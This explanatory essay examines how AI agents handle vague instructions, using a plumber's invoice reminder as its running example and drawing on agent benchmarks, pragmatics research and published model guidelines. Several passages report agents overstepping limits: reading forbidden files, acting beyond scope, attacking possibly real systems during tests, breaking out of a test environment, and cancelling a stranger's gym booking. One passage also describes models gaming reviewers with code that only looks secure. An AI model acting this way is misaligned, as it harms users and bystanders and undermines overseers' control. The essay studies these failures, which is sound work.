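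The constraint result is the most worrying of the three because the work looks finished. If the agent doesn't send Karen's reminder, the plumber will eventually notice, but he can't tell from a good email that the agent read his whole mailbox to write it. One AM-Bench task asked for a report on a server's access log. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 12 reports in two harnesses, half with full instructions and half with ambiguous constraints. The reports were byte-for-byte identical, yet in five of the runs the agent had broken the limits on what it could access.

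However, Huang and colleagues did more than leave out the constraints. In the full version of a meeting-scheduling task, the request forbids the agent to open certain protected files, and the tool descriptions warn that the files are private and not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and it also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the files was arguably doing as it was told. The near-total loss of compliance therefore shows the combined effect of removing a limit and making the forbidden route look helpful, and an ordinary omission might do less damage. The plumber's agent would face a milder version of this problem if its email tool offered to search every message he had ever received.

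Missing information led to fewer successes than ambiguous information for all three parts of the specification. Each kind of gap lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks.

Agents that did well with complete instructions didn't always do well with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with full specifications but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the six incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with full specifications and first when the goal was missing. The effect of the harness depended on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the incomplete versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A buyer who compares agents only on carefully written tasks could easily choose the wrong one for someone who writes like the plumber.

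### What questions might have recovered

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. (LHAW, another benchmark, gives agents a tool for asking the user.) Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers might have achieved by looking at how the same model and harness performed on the fully specified version of the same task. For each run, they calculated

> estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

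*C* is 1 if the agent asked the user for information or permission and 0 if it didn't. *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. *F* is the share of the three matching fully specified runs that succeeded. If the agent didn't ask, the formula leaves *J* unchanged. If it asked and then failed, but the same system succeeded in two of its three fully specified runs, the run counts as two-thirds of a success. The estimated gain is the average difference between the formula's result and *J*.

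| Gap | Runs that asked | Estimated gain in success (points) | Share of recoverable failures reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 6.6 | 12.7% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 24.1 | 37.0% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 6.6 | 13.2% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 9.6 | 16.5% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 3.1 | 7.0% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 3.2 | 4.2% |

The last column gives the share of failures that occurred in runs where the agent asked a question, with each failure weighted by how often the same system succeeded with full information.

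Questions recover very little when constraints are missing, because the agents hardly ever asked any. Even after the adjustment, average compliance for the two constraint versions is only 30.1%. When the agent did ask about missing constraints, about 65% of those runs become successes under the estimate. If the agent had asked in every run, success would be 76.5% by the formula, the same as with full instructions. A plausible reason agents rarely asked is that missing constraints don't stop them from working. An agent with no goal can't get far, but an agent with a clear goal and no stated limits can finish without noticing that anything is missing.

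The estimate is optimistic in several ways. It assumes that one question gets the agent all the missing information, even what it didn't ask about, and that the agent then performs as well as if it had known everything from the start. It also ignores any violations before the question, so if the plumber's agent reads his private mail and then asks whether it may, the run can still count as a success. But agents might ask more often with a user present, since at least one of the harnesses, Codex, ran in a non-interactive mode. NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs and the other three harnesses in about 9 to 11%, so how often an agent asks depends heavily on the software around the model.

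### Wrong targets and excessive scope

About 92% of AM-Bench runs with context gaps were compliant, but this figure may overstate how safe such gaps are. The compliance score checks for forbidden actions, and an agent that works on the wrong item may be recorded only as leaving the task incomplete. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such mistakes directly in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 kinds of task in releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. The correct action and the environment were the same for all versions of an instruction.

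A program compared the system's state before and after each run. An action on anything other than the intended object counted as *wrong target*, and an action broader or more destructive than necessary counted as *over scope*. A single action could count as both. The plumber's agent has the wrong target if it emails Karen's neighbour about invoice 118, and it exceeds its scope if it emails Karen and every other customer.

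Among the runs in which agents acted, precision about the target made the biggest difference:

| | Target fully identified | Target least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Right action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Over scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Unclear wording about the action did less harm. The share of safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4% as the wording went from clearest to least clear. Agents could often work out the action if they knew its target. Of the runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% crossed at least one boundary, depending on the combination of model and harness. When the runs in which the agent held back are included, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

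Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact target, while Huang and colleagues advise them to state the constraints first. The plumber can do both by writing, "Email Karen about invoice 118, and nobody else."

The agents behaved almost the same regardless of how much damage a mistake could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the effects were contained and in 64.0% when the instruction placed the work on a shared or live system. They asked more questions as the target became less certain. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something specific to ask about, while danger by itself doesn't. Models also differed greatly in how often they asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Anthropic's own harness, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%.

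These tests covered five combinations of model and harness, none with a frontier model of late 2026, and Ji and colleagues had switched off the confirmation prompts that might have caught some errors. The figures therefore don't predict how often agents do damage in normal use, but one pattern probably applies well beyond software. Agents went over scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing an issue or adding a label, but in 77.2% on tasks involving shared infrastructure, where a change affects more than the item named. Similarly, in the plumber's accounts, an email to Karen reaches one person, but if the agent reminds her by switching on the automatic reminders in Reckon One, every customer with an overdue invoice could hear from the plumber.

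## Why people say less than an agent needs

People leave out what they expect the listener to supply. "Send a reminder about the bill" would be a good instruction to an office manager who knew the plumber's business, and a page of detail would make her wonder what was wrong. This habit works well between people who know each other, and the plumber has no particular reason to drop it when he types to an agent.

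### What a listener works out

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) treats ordinary talk as a cooperative activity. Speakers usually follow certain rules, which he calls maxims, and listeners expect them to. Some maxims are about being truthful, relevant and clear. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car with a helper. If you need four screws, you expect the helper to hand you four, not two or six.

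These expectations let people convey more than they say, and Grice called this extra meaning *implicature*. In one of his examples, a man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or has petrol to sell. But his answer would be irrelevant unless he thought both were possible, so the driver can take that as part of the message.

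The office manager can interpret the plumber's six words the same way. He didn't say which bill he meant, and he isn't being difficult, so he must think she can tell. They spent ten minutes that morning grumbling about Karen Doyle's invoice, so that must be the bill, and Karen must be the person to remind.

Grice wrote that a listener doing this kind of reasoning relies on the usual meaning of the words and what they refer to, the maxims, the context, and background knowledge. Both people must also have all of this available, and know or assume that they do. An agent that started yesterday knows the words and probably has a fair grasp of the maxims, but it missed the conversation about Karen. It can still work out that the plumber thinks it's obvious which bill he means. If it then finds two possible bills in the accounts, it can conclude that he is relying on knowledge it doesn't have, which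 is a good reason to ask him. An agent that skips this reasoning will pick the more likely bill.

Even the office manager may not know exactly what the plumber wants. She may be sure that he means Karen, but less sure whether he wants an email or a phone call. Grice pointed out that several explanations may fit what a cooperative speaker said, and that the list may be open-ended.

Grice had doubts about the "no more" half of the maxim, since giving too much information might only waste time. But he also saw that extra detail can mislead, because listeners look for a point in it. If the plumber said "Email Karen about invoice 118, unless she has died", his office manager would think Karen was ill. The clause would guard against a rare mistake by an agent but alarm a person. It might also confuse the agent, since language models learn from text people wrote for one another, but this is a guess.

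### How people check that they understand each other

Two people's *common ground* is what they both know and know that they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how speakers add to it, a process called grounding. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She isn't sure she caught the end, so she says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan hasn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara has understood it. He presents some words, she gives him evidence of how she understood them, and they continue until both believe that she has understood well enough for their current purposes.

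People need more evidence that they have been understood when more is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, imagines Don arranging to meet Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood. By the same reasoning, the plumber should want more evidence that the agent has understood him before it sends Karen a demand than before it puts a note in his own calendar.

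People also try to keep down the total work that speaker and listener do between them. Saying something rough and letting the listener help often takes less effort than composing a perfect sentence. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, propose that speakers prefer to start with a simple noun phrase, which the listener accepts by letting the conversation move on. If the phrase doesn't work, the two of them repair, expand or replace it. "The bill" is such a phrase, and the plumber never meant his six words to be a complete instruction. The office manager might ask "The Doyle one?" and he might say "Yeah", which would take the two of them far less effort than he would need to write a specification.

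Even a cooperative agent can break this arrangement. "Sure, I'll send that reminder" acknowledges the request but doesn't show whether the agent plans to create a calendar note or email Karen. Clark and Brennan consider a relevant next turn good evidence of understanding, because a listener who has misunderstood usually gives an answer that doesn't fit. But the agent's next turn may be the email itself. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper that applies grounding to AI agents, recommends that an agent show the user its interpretation before it commits to an action.

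How much people say also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan observe that changing speakers takes little effort face to face but a lot by letter or email, where each reply is a bit like starting again, so people try to do more in each turn. The plumber's message to his agent looks like chat, but if he sends it and then spends three hours under a sink, he can't answer a question or stop a mistake. He would do better to include as much detail as he would in a letter.

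### Spelling out an everyday remark

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes asking students to spell out what people leave unsaid, as the plumber would have to do for his agent. The students wrote down a real conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers understood they were talking about. One student had told his wife that their son Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without being picked up. His explanation of the remark was more than three times as long. He added that Dana was four, that the two of them were on their way home from nursery school, and that until then someone had always had to lift Dana.

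His wife asked whether he had taken their son, Dana, to the record store. She didn't say what lay behind the question. She had worked out that if Dana used a meter, they must have stopped somewhere. She also knew that her husband had been to the record store, and wanted to know whether he had gone there before or after collecting Dana.

The explanation on the right isn't complete either. It doesn't say why a parent would be pleased about the meter, and a sentence explaining that would leave out something else. Garfinkel gave a reason to expect this when he called the events in such talk "specifically vague", meaning that they have open connections to other events, past and future, and that the speakers intend this. People often wait for a later remark to settle what an earlier one meant. He contrasted this with choosing a remark's meaning from a fixed set, which is roughly what the old voice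 assistants did with their commands and slots. If he is right, spelling out a remark has no natural end, and people stop when they have said enough for the occasion.

Garfinkel also had 23 students ask friends and relatives to clarify ordinary remarks, without explaining why. When a woman said she'd had a flat tyre, a student asked what she meant. She answered, "A flat tire is a flat tire", and called it a crazy question. A man who asked how a student was went red when the student asked in what regard, and said he was only trying to be polite. These are anecdotes from 25 encounters, and the students chose questions that no sensible listener would ask. They show that people feel entitled to be understood without explaining themselves, but not that the plumber would resent being asked which customer he meant.

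People have to interpret even a carefully written plan when they carry it out. Suchman's (1985) Xerox study, *Plans and Situated Actions*, quotes Garfinkel's view that the situations people describe are "essentially vague" and change as people deal with them. Suchman argued that people act in response to their circumstances and that plans derive from such action, whereas many cognitive scientists at the time held that a plan comes before an action and prescribes it, in as much detail as anyone likes. A profile of her, Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, quotes her as saying that people refer to a plan along the way but must "actively bring it to bear" on the circumstances they meet. In her copier research, an expert system assumed that people were carrying out a plan, but that wasn't enough for it to track what they were doing, because it had so little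 access to their actions.

Under the plumber's long specification, the agent holds the email if Karen's invoice doesn't match his quote. Suppose he quoted $480 plus parking, and the invoice is for only $480. Whether they match depends on why he left the parking off. He could add a rule about parking, but the next job may involve a skip or a second visit, which that rule wouldn't cover.

### What law and custom add to a contract

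In theory, an employer and a worker could sign a complete contract, which sets what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts leave most of this out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons from the economic and legal literature. They argue that designers leave gaps in AI reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour in training, for similar reasons. The plumber's instruction is arguably closer to a contract than a reward function is, because the instruction and the contract both consist of words that someone has to interpret.

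| Why contracts leave something out | A parallel in the plumber's instruction |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | Karen has died |
| Finding and drafting the term costs too much | Every way a payment might be delayed |
| A court couldn't verify it at reasonable cost | "Be friendly" |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | Whether to write again next week |
| The parties expect a third party to fill the gap | His accountant will handle a disputed bill |
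| Silence has a strategic advantage | He doesn't say he is short of cash, in case Karen finds out |

Adding terms to a contract can even make it worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on workers with several duties, where strong incentives for the duties that are easier to measure can draw effort away from the rest. If developers score an agent only on how quickly invoices get paid, it might learn to neglect the customer's goodwill.

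Contracts work despite their gaps because courts fill some of them and custom fills many more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example about a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over, since nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase. She reads an implied term about breaking things into the contract because she knows how other people would react. Her employer might charge her for the vase or fire her, other people might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Likewise, the plumber's office manager doesn't need to be told not to threaten Karen with court.

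An AI agent may lack this support because it can't predict what people would condemn, or because the prediction carries no weight in its choices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that penalties such as dismissal would be hard to transfer to a machine. They suggest building something like a conscience instead, so that the system counts it as a loss when it predicts that people would judge an action wrong. They consider writing down all the norms as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, nobody would care about the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to the patients. Their proposal is a conjecture and a research agenda. They didn't build such a system, so the paper offers no evidence about how well one would work.

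### The argument against complete specification

Put together, these ideas give an argument that the plumber can't solve his problem just by writing more:

1. Nobody can list in advance every circumstance that matters to a task.
2. Listing the circumstances people can think of costs more than most of them are worth.
3. The speaker doesn't know which ones the listener will miss.
4. So a longer instruction can't be the whole remedy.

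The relevant circumstances can all be listed for a game of noughts and crosses, but not for an email to a customer, as Karen's death showed. The plumber can still provide for circumstances he hasn't listed. The most useful sentence he could add may be "If anything looks odd, ask me first", which covers many cases he would never think of. But it works only if the agent sees the warning signs and is a good judge of what is odd. An agent that isn't allowed to open the son's email won't find anything odd about Karen's invoice.

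Suppose the plumber's time is worth $90 an hour and a clause takes him 20 seconds to write, so each clause costs him 50 cents. A clause is worth writing if the chance that it matters this time, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, is more than 50 cents. If it guards against a one-in-a-thousand mistake that would cost him $100, it is worth only 10 cents, and he should leave it out. If he wrote a hundred such clauses, he would spend $50 worth of time to avoid an expected loss of $10.

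That calculation changes if he can reuse the clause. Over 200 reminders, the same sentence prevents $20 of expected losses and still costs 50 cents to write. Standing instructions and invoicing software settings can therefore be much more detailed than one-off requests. An agent could also draft the clauses, so that he would only have to read them. Even a rare mistake can justify a clause if it is bad enough. The claim about cost is therefore sound for a single errand with modest stakes, but much weaker for work that he repeats.

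The most important reason is probably that the plumber doesn't know what the agent will miss. If he knew that it couldn't tell which customer he meant, he could write "Email Karen about invoice 118, and nobody else", and he wouldn't need the other clauses. But speakers tend not to see such gaps. *Contributing to Discourse* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that a speaker assumes the audience takes for granted everything the speaker does. It adds that what people take for granted usually doesn't differ too drastically between them, but it may differ that much between a person and a new agent. Grice made a similar point about information in general, that a listener may later want answers to questions the speaker can't identify in advance.

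People get better at this with practice. After a few mistakes, the plumber will learn that he has to tell his agent who Karen is, just as he once learned what his office manager needed to hear. What he learned may no longer apply when he changes agents or the vendor replaces the model. The agent could also tell him what information is missing, but that would solve the problem through conversation rather than just a longer instruction.

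The conclusion holds for errands like sending a reminder, but it is modest. Detail still helps, since the agents in Huang and colleagues' tests did far better with full specifications. A few well-chosen words can tell an agent most of what it needs to know, but the speaker often can't tell which words those are.

### Where forms and formal languages work

People can be exact when they need to be. Clark and Brennan describe British callers who asked directory enquiries for a phone number and repeated it back over 70% of the time. Operators broke long numbers into groups, and callers spelled out their names. These routines work because everyone knows beforehand what kind of answer is needed and can tell whether the digits match.

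A checklist could do the same for much of the plumber's errand. A form asking for the recipient, invoice, date and channel would take him a few seconds to fill in and would prevent the two mistakes he is most likely to suffer, an unwanted email and a missing one. Programming languages go further by giving each statement only one meaning, so software can send thousands of reminders without asking anyone what "overdue" means. The objection to the argument above therefore holds wherever someone can decide in advance which facts matter and collect them in a standard form.

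This no longer holds when someone has to decide how the form applies to events. Suppose Karen replies, "I thought we said less than that." The form may have a box for disputed invoices, but someone has to decide whether her remark is a dispute. A formal language doesn't help with that decision, supply missing information or correct a mistaken belief. If the accounts don't yet show Karen's payment, a program with one exact meaning will still send her a reminder.

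### General knowledge and knowledge of Karen

A strong, more recent objection is that language models already have our background knowledge, because they were trained on a vast amount of human writing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot had no information about vases, but a current model can explain why people value them and when it would be excusable to break one. The plumber doesn't need to tell it what an overdue invoice is, or that people dislike being chased for money they don't owe.

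Agents don't always use what they know. Goel and Gurevych found that agents leaked much less when told to think about the recipient first. That instruction added no facts about colleagues or privacy, so the agents must already have known a good deal that they weren't using.

The larger problem is that no amount of general text contains the facts about this plumber and this customer. Perhaps Karen is his sister's neighbour, and he told her over the fence that she could pay after her holiday. A model may have learned that tradespeople often make such arrangements, but not whether he made one. Some of the facts will be in his email or accounts, where an agent with permission can look for them, but only he and Karen would know about a spoken promise.

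Long and Chilton's invented example of a flight booking shows the difference between general knowledge and knowledge of one person's preferences. A user at Columbia University asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. The agent proposes flying from LaGuardia to Reagan National for under $400, because those airports are closer to Columbia and the conference. Any model with broad general knowledge could work that out. The user then replies that JFK would be fine if it saved at least $100. No map or guidebook contains that preference, and he may not have settled on the figure until the agent made its offer.

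To have common ground, the plumber and the agent must also each know what the other knows. Suppose the agent has read every email between Karen and the plumber, including one in which she promises to pay on Friday. If the plumber doesn't know that the agent has read that email, he can't rely on it to wait until Friday. And if the agent assumes that he remembers her promise, it may think he wants to chase her anyway.

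## Filling the gaps without asking

An agent that has little common ground with the plumber can still act on "send a reminder about the bill" without asking him. It can read the words literally, apply a default, infer the missing details from context, or state an assumption and go on. Real agents mix these methods, and each method fails in its own way. Suppose Karen's invoice 118 is overdue and the plumber's bill from his supplier is due on Thursday. The agent can see both in his accounts, but he means only one of them.

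### Literal readings, defaults, inferences and assumptions

An agent that gives the words a *literal reading* does what they require and adds as little as possible. An email to the plumber himself containing only "Reminder: the bill" would satisfy his instruction and tell him nothing he didn't know. Literal reading is the right method when the user has chosen his words carefully. If he writes "Email Karen about invoice 118, and nobody else", he doesn't want the agent to look for a deeper meaning. The method fails when the words only roughly describe what he wants. It also doesn't protect him from actions he never thought to forbid.

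A *default* is the choice an agent makes when nobody has told it otherwise. The developer might have set reminders to go into the user's own calendar at nine the next morning unless the user names somebody else. Once the plumber knows this, he can predict what the agent will do and write "remind Karen" when he means Karen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes many defaults, partly to make the models predictable. A default also reflects somebody's view of which mistake is worse. This one avoids bothering a customer by mistake, but whenever the plumber forgets to name the customer, nobody chases the invoice. It would suit an office worker who mostly sets reminders for himself better than a plumber who mostly chases other people.

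*Inference from context* means working out the missing details from evidence such as past invoices and messages. Suppose that 16 of his last 20 reminders were for customers and 4 were for himself. From habit alone, the odds that he means a customer are 4:1. But the agent also sees that he opened the supplier's bill five minutes ago. If he does that before 40% of the reminders he wants for himself and only 5% of those for customers, it is eight times as likely when the reminder is for him. The odds that he means a customer fall to 4:8, a one-in-three chance. An agent that can't see what he has opened would put the chance at 80% and email Karen. To guess better, the agent therefore needs wider access to his affairs, which he may not want to give.

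An agent can also explain away evidence that it has guessed wrong. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes an incident in Anthropic's tests of its agents' hacking skills. The instructions described the targets as a simulation, but by mistake the agents could also reach real systems. One model noticed evidence that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise, and kept attacking them.

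With a *stated assumption*, the agent picks a reading, tells the user which one, and goes ahead. The statement is of little use to the plumber unless it comes before the email. "I'll email Karen about invoice 118 at four o'clock unless you stop me" gives him a chance to object, but only if he sees it before four. The agent may also state the wrong assumption. It might mention that it chose a friendly tone but not that it chose which customer to email, perhaps because it never noticed there was a choice.

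| Method | What the agent does | If he meant Karen's invoice | If he meant the supplier's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | Emails him "Reminder: the bill" | Karen hears nothing | He gets a note that doesn't say which bill |
| Default | Puts "the bill" in his calendar for tomorrow | Karen hears nothing | He gets a note in time, and can probably tell which bill it means |
| Inference from habit | Emails Karen | Karen gets her reminder | Karen gets an email he didn't want, and he may forget the supplier |
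| Inference from habit, with the assumption stated afterwards | Emails Karen and tells him | Karen gets her reminder | He discovers the mistake after the email has gone |

No approach in the table works in both cases. Inference does best when the evidence is good, but a wrong inference sends Karen a mistaken reminder, while a wrong default affects only the plumber's calendar.

### "Do what I mean", and how deep the meaning goes

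People who find literal agents exasperating want one that will "do what I mean". Such an agent uses whatever evidence it has to work out what the speaker meant, and acts on that. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed a variant called "do what I mean and check", in which the agent also confirms its interpretation when it is unsure or when a mistake would have large consequences. He compares it to a good employee preparing a report for the boss for the first time, who begins by repeating back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. This employee wouldn't clear the boss's diary without asking, even if they were sure that the boss badly needed a holiday.

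Herd offers the idea as a stopgap for systems much more powerful than an email assistant. It is attractive because the system would need a working knowledge of what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than a correct theory of ethics. Language models already have a good deal of that knowledge.

Critics object that "what I mean" can be read at several depths. For the plumber's instruction, they might run like this:

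1. What his words require: some reminder about some bill.
2. What he has in mind as he types: an email to Karen.
3. What he would choose after a moment's thought: a text message, because Karen rarely reads her email.
4. What he would choose if he had read everything the agent has read: another month to pay, because Karen has written to say that she lost her job.
5. What his considered values favour: perhaps forgiving the debt, because he would rather be a kind neighbour than a prompt collector.

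Few people would mind if the agent sent a text instead of an email. If it cancelled a $480 invoice because it reasoned that the user is kind at heart, the user would be rightly furious. But each step from the first case to the second uses the same sort of reasoning as the one before, and the critics argue that there is no objective point at which understanding a request turns into moral philosophy. People stop where they do because they share a complicated sense of what is normal. Telling the agent to "do what I mean" doesn't help, since that phrase can be read at the same five depths.

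In the critics' example, someone tells a newly built and very powerful AI to distribute a cure for ageing, and imagines helicopters spraying it. The AI might use aeroplanes because they are more efficient. It might warn that some governments could react rashly, or conclude that the person really wants everyone to flourish and pursue that instead. The critics think that choosing the wrong depth of interpretation could be catastrophic with a system this powerful.

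Herd replies that a competent agent checks when it is unsure, so it doesn't have to settle the depth by itself. It could forward Karen's message about her job to the plumber and let him decide what to do about the invoice. That answers much of the objection, provided the agent knows when it is unsure. If it has picked the wrong bill but is confident in its choice, it won't check with him. And if it misunderstands what he wants, it may also misunderstand what he would want it to check.

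The reply works better in the plumber's case than in the case of the cure for ageing. The plumber knows Karen and his own business, so he can judge any interpretation the agent shows him. A person supervising a far more capable system might not understand its plan well enough to tell whether the plan matches what they meant.

### The dispute over literal-minded AI

Around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety expected designers to give a powerful AI one exact goal, perhaps as a formula for scoring outcomes. They worried that the goal would look right in ordinary cases but differ slightly from what people wanted, and that the AI would pursue it rigidly even where the difference mattered. The stock example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as it can, which does so at the expense of everything else, including people. An AI could fail this way even if it knew exactly what its makers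 had meant, because it would still pursue the goal they had written.

Language models don't fit that picture very well. If the plumber tells one to "do whatever it takes" to get Karen to pay, it will most likely write her a firm email. The claim is that current models usually *act* on the intended meaning as well as understand it. On this view, the older worry was misguided in one respect, because systems with quite general abilities don't normally carry out ordinary requests in a disastrously literal way.

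Those who still worry answer that this shows little about stronger or more autonomous systems. Suppose reviewers reward a model for writing code in which they can find no security flaws. Until the model can write flaws that the reviewers can't see, it would behave the same whether it aimed to write secure code or to satisfy the reviewers, so its good record wouldn't show which aim it had. After that, it would earn the same reward for code that only looks secure as for code that is secure. They also expect a stronger system to come across facts and options that its user never considered, where the ordinary meaning of a request gives it little guidance.

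Autonomy makes a difference even without greater intelligence, because a person reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks. Zhu gives an example from a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, in which agents had to solve a set of test problems. The agents presumably understood the wording of their instructions, but they broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked another company's systems. Zhu calls this an extreme case of specification gaming, which means achieving a measurable objective while defeating its purpose.

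The evidence so far suggests that current models are good at understanding what ordinary phrases are intended to mean, but much less reliable about limits that nobody has written down. Huang and colleagues found this when they removed the constraints from their tasks. An agent that has more tools and works longer without supervision has more of these unwritten limits to break.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

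Both companies publish rules against taking a request too literally or reading too much into it. OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. If the intent is still unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate.

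The rules are stricter when the model can act. OpenAI wants it to err on the side of caution and limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, and it counts sending an email as a side effect that may be impossible to reverse. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean towards confirming before it does anything with serious consequences. It must also never pursue a goal that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, it may advise a user on how to handle a difficult colleague, but it must not write to the colleague on its own initiative. Similarly, if the plumber asks how to raise the bill with Karen, the agent must not email her.

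For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. It covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause. The model may not go outside this scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest. When a timer runs out, the model loses its authority until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and further details. The plumber's form might allow the agent to read the accounts and draft emails until five o'clock, but someone would have to think to add whose bill it is under further details.

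These rules come from the October 2025 text, which OpenAI updated in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which could help when the plumber asks for "another" reminder that would be the first. They also mention a new section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which could help when he expects an agent to come back next week and it can't. The notes list no change to the rules on guessing, though they refer to other small, undescribed changes.

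Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, relies more on judgement than on procedure. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

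Claude should also consider the user's final goals and what Anthropic calls background desiderata, the standards a user would expect Claude to meet but might not mention even if asked to explain the goal. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing one, it should point it out but not necessarily fix it. This is a sensible way to handle the deeper readings of the plumber's request. An agent that notices two more overdue customers while looking up Karen's invoice can tell him about them and let him decide whether to write to them.

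Anthropic warns Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". It doesn't say how much doubt makes an ambiguity genuine. A two-in-three chance that the plumber means the supplier's bill surely leaves enough doubt, but a nine-in-ten chance might not. OpenAI's "as appropriate" is no more exact. Anthropic accepts this kind of imprecision because it thinks rules often fail to anticipate situations and good judgement adapts better, though less predictably. OpenAI's scope gives a user firmer limits, but somebody still has to decide what goes into it.

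Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution.

### The gym class and the stranger's reservation

CSIRO's Zhu also describes a case from Australia in which a user asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The agent found that the gym's booking software displayed restrictions to people but didn't enforce them, and it booked further ahead than they allowed. When the user asked to be moved up a waitlist, the agent cancelled somebody else's reservation, which the user hadn't told it to do.

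Read literally, the request permitted the cancellation. The stated goal was a higher place on the list, and the agent achieved it. The user presumably also wanted other people to keep the classes they had booked, but nobody says this when asking for a place in a class. The agent could have filled this gap without knowing anything about this particular user. OpenAI's assumption about the average, reasonable person would have covered it, and so would a default of changing only the user's own bookings. Anthropic tells Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, which would include the person who lost the reservation.

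The request may have had no acceptable solution, since a waitlist normally moves only when somebody drops out. In that case, the agent should have told the user that it couldn't move them up. An agent that treats every request as achievable is likely to find a method that its user had assumed was ruled out. Zhu's brief account doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the limits or understood them and went ahead anyway.

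The gym user might never have noticed anything wrong, because the request had worked for them. The person who lost out was a stranger, who couldn't correct the agent and may not have known an agent was involved. Karen would be in much the same position if the plumber's agent chased her for a bill he had told her could wait.

### Making a wrong guess cheap

One response to the gym case is a rule against cancelling other people's bookings. Zhu thinks such rules may help, but nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. Inspecting a plan is easier than anticipating it, since almost anyone who saw "cancel somebody else's booking" on a list of proposed steps would object.

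A *preview* gives the user that chance by showing what the agent is about to do. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the model sends back a summary of the plan. It includes an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a $4,000 spending limit, neither of which the user had mentioned. The user can see these guesses and correct them before any money is spent.

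A *draft* works similarly. If the agent writes an email to Karen and leaves it unsent, the plumber can send it with one click or delete it. Drafting doesn't make the agent more likely to choose the right bill, but if it chooses wrongly, the plumber loses a few seconds and Karen never sees the mistake.

*Reversible actions* take effect at once but can be undone. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model offers to archive the promotions instead, so the user can recover them, and to list the newsletters before it unsubscribes from any. OpenAI prefers actions the model can easily undo itself to those the user would have to clean up. OpenAI also suggests a backup or a trial run before a step that can't be undone.

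Actions that are easy to undo also let the agent cover more than one reading. It could put a note about the supplier's bill in the plumber's calendar and leave a draft to Karen in his email. Whichever bill he meant, he would have most of what he wanted and one small thing to delete. This is better than every option in the table above and probably the best way to handle his six-word instruction without asking, although Karen has to wait until he looks at his drafts.

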